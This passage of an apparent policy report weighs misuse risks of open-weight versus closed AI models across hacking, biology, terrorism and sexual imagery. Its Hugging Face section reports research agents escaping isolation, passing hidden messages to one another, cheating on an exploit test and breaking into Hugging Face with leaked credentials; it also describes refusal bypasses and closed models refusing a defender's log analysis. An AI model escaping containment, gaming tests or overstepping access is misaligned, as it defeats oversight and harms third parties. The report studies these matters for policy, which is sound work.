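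AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models did original security research to solve problems, something AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

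A price of $168 a run would deter very few criminals. The developer's control over who uses the model and for what keeps this ability from them, and publishing the weights would remove that control.

### How far behind the open models are

AISI published its first public estimate of the capability lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on The Last Ones. Someone with little security experience, such as a data analyst, could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually required more than ten years in the field.

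On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the range, where it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability at release.

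AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks hacking skill or is bad at sustaining a long plan.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reached a similar figure with its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still well below the best closed models of the time, solving 39% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

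Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

How much that single success matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders. Ten runs are also too few to establish the rate, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to over 40%.

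The lag between closed and open models depends heavily on whether it is measured by first completion or by reliability. An open model first completed the range about three months after a closed one did, but the best closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten, and no open model had come close to that rate.

K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports ExploitBench scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

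The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking skills. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, which it denies, it would have collected few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. K3's weakness is consistent with this explanation but could have other causes, and Anthropic found that distillation can pass on some hacking ability even without such examples.

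Another open model soon did better than K3. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two scores come from different versions of the test, and Z.ai's version may be slightly easier, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on it and 21.4% on CAISI's.

GLM-5.3 lags further behind closed models on a broader index, Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open-weight model on the index, but only matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026.

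| Measured by | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Several hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | Several hacking tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Leading open models of 2026 | 4 months on average |

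These figures all measure how long open models took in the past to reach a level that closed models had already passed. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Haigh of the NCSC does make a forecast, citing a lag of four to six months and expecting open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

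Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These savings help small companies that want to check their own code, as well as criminals who want to try the same attack on a thousand companies.

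### Refusals that depend on the stated purpose

An attacker may not have to remove an open-weight model's safeguards before using it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

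The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports similar results from SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the group could not finish testing it.

These results support the claim that closed services offer more protection against misuse. That protection also hinders defenders, because a defender who gave Opus 4.7 the same tasks for a legitimate reason would probably have got the same refusals. GLM-5.2 would have helped both the defender and the attacker. Filtering the training data would not easily solve this, since models learn offensive and defensive skills from much the same material.

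### The lag as a head start

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The lag protects a computer only if someone finds a flaw, the software's maker fixes it and the computer's owner installs the fix before attackers get an open model that can find the same flaw.

Suppose defenders find *r* flaws a month with a new closed model. Each flaw takes *F* months to fix and *I* months to install everywhere, and open models catch up after *L* months. Only flaws found in the first *L* − *F* − *I* months are closed in time, so their number is

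r × (L − F − I)

If fixing the flaws and installing the fixes take longer than the lag, the number is zero. It can't exceed the number of flaws the model can find, which is 600 in this invented example.

| Invented case | Lag | Flaws found a month | Time to fix | Time to install | Closed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months | 100 | 1 month | 2 months | 300 |
| Shorter lag | 4 months | 100 | 1 month | 2 months | 100 |
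| Shorter lag, faster discovery | 4 months | 200 | 1 month | 2 months | 200 |
| Shorter lag, faster installation | 4 months | 100 | 1 month | Almost none | 300 |

When the lag shrinks by two months, defenders lose two-thirds of the benefit. Finding flaws twice as fast recovers half of that loss. Installing fixes almost immediately recovers all of it, because cutting installation time by a month helps defenders as much as adding a month of lag.

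The same head start can help some organisations and do nothing for others. A browser may update itself within days, but the developer jyn points out in *a year to fix security* that critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid downtime, and that a fix for Linux does not help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. If a hospital takes a year to update its equipment, a six-month head start will not get that equipment patched in time.

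Two assumptions in the model favour closed release: that defenders look for the same flaws attackers would use, and that attackers have no comparable tool until an open model catches up. But some attackers already misuse closed models, and a state could build or steal its own.

### What defenders fixed with early access

Developers have set up programmes that give vetted defenders more hacking ability than the public gets. Anthropic offers Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that Glasswing covered about 200 organisations and that its participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. That figure does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

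Firefox offers better evidence because Mozilla counts its fixes. Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the browser and found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025, and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

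Better models were only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits large improvements in how staff directed the models and filtered out false reports. The number of fixes doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws. The speed still matters, and in the head-start model, Mozilla's discovery rate rose about fourteenfold.

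Few software projects have Mozilla's staff or its relationship with Anthropic. Small projects can get an open model more easily, and finding bugs is what open models do best. Sivesind reports that in tests by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model at finding flaws. CAISI found a much larger gap in writing exploits. A volunteer who maintains a small program could therefore get much of the help needed to find flaws from an open model, without anyone's approval.

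Some people conclude from the same facts that restricting closed models achieves little. Lawfare takes seriously the argument that restricting Mythos is pointless because open models are already good enough for criminals to use for many hacking tasks. The argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them or carrying out long attacks, where closed models still had a clear lead in the July tests.

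### Attacks built from the fixes

Publishing a fix can help an attacker. Comparing the program before and after the change can reveal the flaw, which remains on every computer that hasn't been updated. Attackers used to need scarce experts to turn a fix into an exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did this on its own for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that it built 8 complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. When the company switched off the safeguards on its publicly available models, they could also do this, but less often than Mythos Preview.

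An open model can now do some of this too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in the browser's code but had not yet sent to users. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

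Attackers who work this way don't have to wait for an open model that can find the flaw on its own. The defenders have already found it for them. The number of flaws that are public but not yet fixed on users' machines is, on average,

r × I

In the starting case above, that is 100 × 2 = 200 flaws at any time. If defenders found only 10 a month before they got the new model, the number was 20 then. Finding and fixing flaws ten times as fast therefore exposes slow users to ten times as many known flaws, unless installation speeds up too. If everyone installed fixes within three days, or about a tenth of a month, the number would fall to 10.

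Keeping software flaws secret offers less protection than it used to. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. But Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rough idea of what it was about, before the public fix came out. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days, and to take systems off the internet if they can't update or monitor them.

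This is the best reason to share Amodei's doubt that wide access favours defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes the same point in The Next Web, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Delangue is right about software that one company can update everywhere at once, and Papadatos is right about equipment that thousands of owners have to update themselves.

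Evidence from real attacks is thin. In *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. In GuidePoint Security's copy of the article, he also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen in real attacks were not very good. The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department by December, but it did not identify the models.

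### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides of the argument now cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because a closed developer's models carried out the attack and an open-weight model helped the victim investigate it.

The attackers were AI agents running inside OpenAI. In May and June, the company had begun training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant to keep most of the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, but some got around both restrictions and left messages for other agents on an internal system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams noticed this in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its full extent, and the tests resumed after they repaired the system. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and built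 a new message board.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of the agents working on those began searching for answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed. Over the next few days, the agents used those credentials and previously unknown flaws to break in. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data.

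The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already cheated to get the text that counted as the answer. They carried on because a published description of ExploitGym said the test also checked how a solver had obtained that text, though OpenAI's version did not check this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company contained the attack and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later technical report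 describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

To investigate, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the material to leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

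Hugging Face had a commercial interest in praising open models, but its complaint about the filters is plausible. An analyst at another company told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly refused to examine exploits and other evidence of attacks.

### What the case supports

The case gives defenders of open weights an example of a benefit that a closed service failed to provide. Hugging Face needed help immediately and could not wait for a company to approve its account. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) concludes that banning Chinese models would not have stopped an American company's models running in an American data centre. The danger spread beyond OpenAI even though the weights were private.

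GLM-5.2's part in the defence was limited, however. Hugging Face's existing alert system had already detected the attack, and the open model helped reconstruct what had happened. Reading a log requires much less hacking ability than breaking into a network. GLM-5.2 did this work despite being several months behind the frontier, so the case supports publishing useful models of that kind, but it does not show that defenders need the weights of the most dangerous ones.

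Supporters of closed platforms can point out that the agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers would encounter. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the filters on the company's public services would have detected the activity as unsafe, though OpenAI made this claim after the event and about its own product. If the claim is true, the attack shows what a highly capable model can do without those filters, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it that way. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon.

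OpenAI could also withdraw the main model afterwards, and reports that it shut the model down, encrypted it and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026). It added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders as well, which suggests that closed developers can fix the problem with the filters by approving investigators in advance. But OpenAI did this after the emergency, and a small company that has never applied would face the same obstacle. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

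### Data that would show who gains

To test the head-start model, researchers would need the following dates for each serious flaw:

- when a closed model found it;
- when the software's maker published a fix;
- when half of the affected computers had installed the fix, and when 90% had;
- when an open model could first find or exploit the flaw;
- when someone first used it in an attack.

Software makers and security companies already hold much of this information. Testers could supply the date for open models by running each new release on a private collection of old flaws, but they would have to make sure the model had not learned the answers in training.

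If most computers had the fix before open models could exploit the flaw, and few attacks followed, the lag between closed and open models would have given defenders enough time. If attacks on unpatched machines rose soon after an open model could exploit the flaw, that would support withholding such models for longer. If attacks began well before then, attackers would have had another way to exploit it, and closure would have given defenders less time than the lag suggests.

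Researchers would also have to separate the effect of open models from the general growth in hacking. They could compare attacks over the same months on two groups of flaws, one that a newly released open model can exploit and one that no open model can. If, hypothetically, attacks on the first group rose from 20 to 50 a month while attacks on the second rose from 20 to 30, the model's release might account for about 20 of the 30 extra monthly attacks on the first group. The estimate would be wrong if attackers preferred the first group for another reason, such as those flaws being easier to exploit by hand.

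The benefits of open models need measuring as well. Software projects could record which flaws they found only because they had open models, and companies recovering from an attack could record how often a closed service refused to help and how long the refusals delayed them. Police and security firms could record whether attackers used an open or a closed model when seized computers or account records show it. Without those records, a government facing a rise in AI-assisted attacks would not know whether to restrict open weights or press closed developers for better enforcement.

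## Biological, terrorist and sexual-abuse misuse of released models

Evidence about other kinds of misuse is more uneven than evidence about hacking. Investigators can count abusive images and sometimes identify the people in them. For terrorism, researchers have mostly tested which requests models will answer. Biological weapons could kill the most people, but the evidence on them consists of exam scores and a few trials with volunteers.

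### Why defence takes longer in biology

A software company can send a fix to hundreds of millions of computers within days. The nearest equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine, which scientists have to design, test on volunteers and produce in bulk before health workers can give it to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took an exceptionally short time to reach approval, about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. AI may shorten the design stage, but volunteers' immune systems still take weeks to respond, and factories have to make the doses.

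The disease spreads in the meantime. If 100 people catch a new virus and total infections double every week, with no immunity or precautions to slow the spread, the total reaches 102,400 after ten weeks and about 105 million after twenty. Defenders also have to prepare for many possible diseases, while an attacker needs only one. For these reasons, Amodei doubted that giving everyone the same model would favour defenders.

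Governments can prepare in advance some protections that work against many diseases, such as masks, better ventilation and the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the American developer Reflection AI's first open-weight model, includes a test of whether 13 open-weight models could get such sequences past screening software. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. The test suggests that screening companies should test their systems against open models, but it does not show that commercial screening would fail, because nobody ordered any DNA and a panel of AI models marked the answers.

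The speed of biological work limits attackers too. They need equipment, materials and practical skill, so a model adds little danger unless it can make up for what they lack.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this question took place in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The tasks used harmless materials but resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

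Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced this difference.

This surprised people who had relied on exam scores. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and had a staff member working on the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle equipment. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

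The AI group did have some advantages. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group typically finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

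After seeing how few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes effects from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rate, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

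### Why the trial does not show that released models are safe

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because far fewer people completed the core sequence than Hong and colleagues had expected. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, build a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work for only four hours a day and could not study at home, while an attacker might have years. The trial also tested people one at a time, so it gives little evidence about what a group that includes a trained biologist could do.

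Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory.

All the models in the trial were closed, but their providers had switched off the safety classifiers, so the results are also relevant to open models of similar ability. If open models trail closed ones by four to six months, they probably matched the trial's models in general ability by early 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

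### Trials and tests since then

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer for up to 13 hours. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 57 novices took part. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored the experts on several tests. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were either not getting the best answers or not recognising them.

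The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If that is the main obstacle, better models may not help novices much until someone finds a better way to teach manual skills.

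The models' own mistakes may have been another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with RAND researchers to review the chat records and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They looked at a task that participants had to plan by choosing materials from a list before doing the physical work.

The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. As a share of those 29, the 12 successes come to 41%.

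That figure may be too high for the group as a whole, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, it suggests that lack of manual skill does not fully explain the low success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect. No laboratory trial of similar size has yet reported results for 2026 models.

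Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran a smaller trial that tested written plans instead of laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help. If people with only the internet would also have scored zero, the person who scored 56 may have got a lot of help from Kimi K3. With so few participants, though, that person may simply have been unusually able. The average score is a poor guide to the risk, because a model that greatly helped one novice in ten would be worrying even if it didn't help the other nine.

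Exam scores also continue to rise. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Reflection AI's 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31% on questions matched to their field. But Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real danger.

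Beam got the highest score on the pathogen test, but Reflection AI rated its biological risk as "Limited", partly because other open models were about as good. Comparing Beam with existing AI models is a reasonable way to judge whether publishing it increased the risk, but not whether open models in general have become too capable.

Many of these models also answer dangerous questions with their safeguards intact. Another of Reflection AI's tests gave 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, so it refused far more dangerous requests than most models without blocking much ordinary biology. The test did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct, and the three AI models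 that judged them were among the 13 tested.

### A pilot test of terrorist misuse

Terrorists can do great harm without biological weapons, and models might help them choose a target, avoid the police or make explosives. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, published the pilot results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It had graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed.

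The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, so counting warnings as refusals would make a model look much safer than it is. About a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary search would have provided.

The models complied 17% of the time when the testers said they wanted to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the testers gave research as the reason and left the technical content unchanged. A closed platform can ask for proof that someone is a researcher, which a model cannot check by itself.

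Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret, planning with AI agents and running operations autonomously. The last three subjects are harder to police because a journalist avoiding an authoritarian government may need the same advice as a terrorist avoiding arrest.

Tech Against Terrorism ranked Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. It did not find that the main divide was between open and closed models. A well-trained open model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one when nobody has altered it.

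Refusals had already been removed from two of the open-weight models in the sample, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The finding about open and closed models therefore holds only while the safeguards are intact. The test also measured only the answer to a single question, not whether a closed platform would later notice the user, close the account or contact the police.

The pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. It used text alone, with no follow-up questions and no attempts to trick the models. Each model gave about 92 responses, or three or four for each kind of misuse, which is too few to reliably rank models with similar results. The four closed models tested are also too few to represent closed models in general. The overall compliance rate is probably an underestimate, because real users, unlike the testers, could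 try again after a refusal.

Adam Hadley, who reported the results, is the founder and executive director of Tech Against Terrorism and directs the benchmark. He recommends that developers adopt such tests, built by terrorism specialists, and his organisation would benefit if they did. He does not oppose open weights, but he wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and to publish the results.

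Other terrorism researchers, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, argued in 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, simple and familiar technology. Hadley replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer fits that description, and that there is no account for anyone to monitor. Hadley's argument is weaker for the largest open models, which few people can run at home.

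### Image models and sexual abuse

Many people want to misuse released models to make sexual imagery, and there is already a record of what they do. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had found that open image models were worsening the abuse of real people's likenesses. Later evidence shows how the supply grew.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined deepfake models, which fabricate images of identifiable people, on Hugging Face and the image-model sharing site Civitai. The number of these models rose sharply in August 2024, when the open-weight image model Flux came out. Many of their descriptions indicated that they were meant for sexually explicit images or could produce them. The timing suggests that Flux made deepfakes more accessible, though a count of models does not show how many images people made or how many victims there were.

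People did not have to retrain the whole of Flux for this. On Civitai, 80% of the models in the "Celebrity" category carried a label for low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of changes to add to them. If *W* is a table of weights, the altered table is

W′ = W + B × A

where *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the two together have about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, and anyone who already has the original model can add it.

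The best counts of AI-made child sexual abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it taken down. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts the reports that contained such material. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) and Jacques's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026) give the figures for videos.

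| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,040, calculated from the 14% rise | 8,029 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Reports that contained realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 |

If the first two rows use the same definitions, the number of still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to thousands. These are counts of what analysts found, not of all the imagery that exists, so they depend partly on where analysts looked and how many files each report contained. The 491 reports were less than 0.2% of the 312,030 reports of all kinds that the IWF confirmed in 2025.

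Jacques reports that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

Children are also reporting suspected fake sexual images of themselves to a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. The service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

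None of these counts shows what share of the imagery came from open models. The IWF also found AI-made abuse imagery on companion sites, where users chat with an invented character, and in advertisements on mainstream social media. Some of the trade therefore depends on businesses that authorities can find and pursue, whichever models those businesses use.

### How far the image evidence applies to language models

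Language models stripped of their safeguards have spread in much the same way as altered image models. LoRA also works on language models, and in 2023 researchers used it to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model to about 1% for less than $200. The image evidence is therefore a good guide to how quickly altered models spread when enough people want them.

It is a much poorer guide to the harm they cause. A fake sexual image can harm its victim as soon as someone shares it, and making it takes no further skill, but a plan for a biological weapon harms nobody until someone obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory, where almost everyone in the 2025 trial failed. Far more people also want sexual images than want to start an epidemic.

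Misuse of language models is most like image abuse when the text itself causes the harm, as in harassment, sexual extortion or fraud. For these crimes, wide access to an altered model could lead directly to more victims. Terrorism fits this pattern only partly, because propaganda needs only readers, but an attack also depends on people willing and able to carry it out.

The defences also differ. *Deepfakes on Demand* recommends that sites enforce their own rules more actively and check for safeguards against sexual images of identifiable people. A site can often tell from a model's name or sample pictures that it was made to imitate a particular actress. It would be harder to recognise a language model trained on biology papers for a harmful purpose, because a vaccine laboratory might upload a very similar one.

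### Demonstrated, measured and projected harm

Of the three misuses, only sexual imagery has extensive evidence of harm that has already happened to identifiable people. There is some evidence for terrorism. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures do not show how many cases involved open-weight models or whether the attacks would have failed without AI. Police may also miss the use of a model that leaves no records on a company's server. No publicly known biological attack has involved help from a released model.

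The benchmark scores and trials measure what models can answer and how much they help volunteers under set conditions, but not how many people would use that help to hurt someone.

Projected harm is an estimate of what will follow from a capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the laboratory trial, in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasts for the original trial were far off, with experts and skilled forecasters expecting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence.

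A regulator can wait for demonstrated harm when a crime is common, but waiting works badly for a rare disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people a year use a model to make abusive images, each causing one unit of harm, and that ten people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.01% chance of causing 10 million units. Each kind of misuse causes an average of 10,000 units of harm a year. The images would appear in police records almost immediately, but the chance of a biological attack in any year would be only 0.1%.

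If a new open model then doubled each attacker's chance of success, the average harm from biological attacks would rise to 20,000 units a year. But the probability of a century without an attack would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so a regulator who saw no attacks for a hundred years would learn very little about whether the model had made one more likely.

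## Who answers for a model after others have modified it

An open-weight model may pass through several organisations, any of which may change it, before it reaches someone who misuses it. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes. A fair answer depends on who could see the danger and who could stop it, but the law does not always assign duties on that basis.

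### From developer to user

Suppose a developer publishes a general model. A small firm fine-tunes it to answer questions about medicines and uploads the new version to a hosting site. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own chips and charges for access, offers this version to its customers. One customer builds it into a health app. A user of the app asks how to poison a relative, and the model answers because the fine-tuning accidentally made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

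| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training and tests, and any altered versions that people publish | The release, but not the use of copies | Testing and documentation, where the law requires them |
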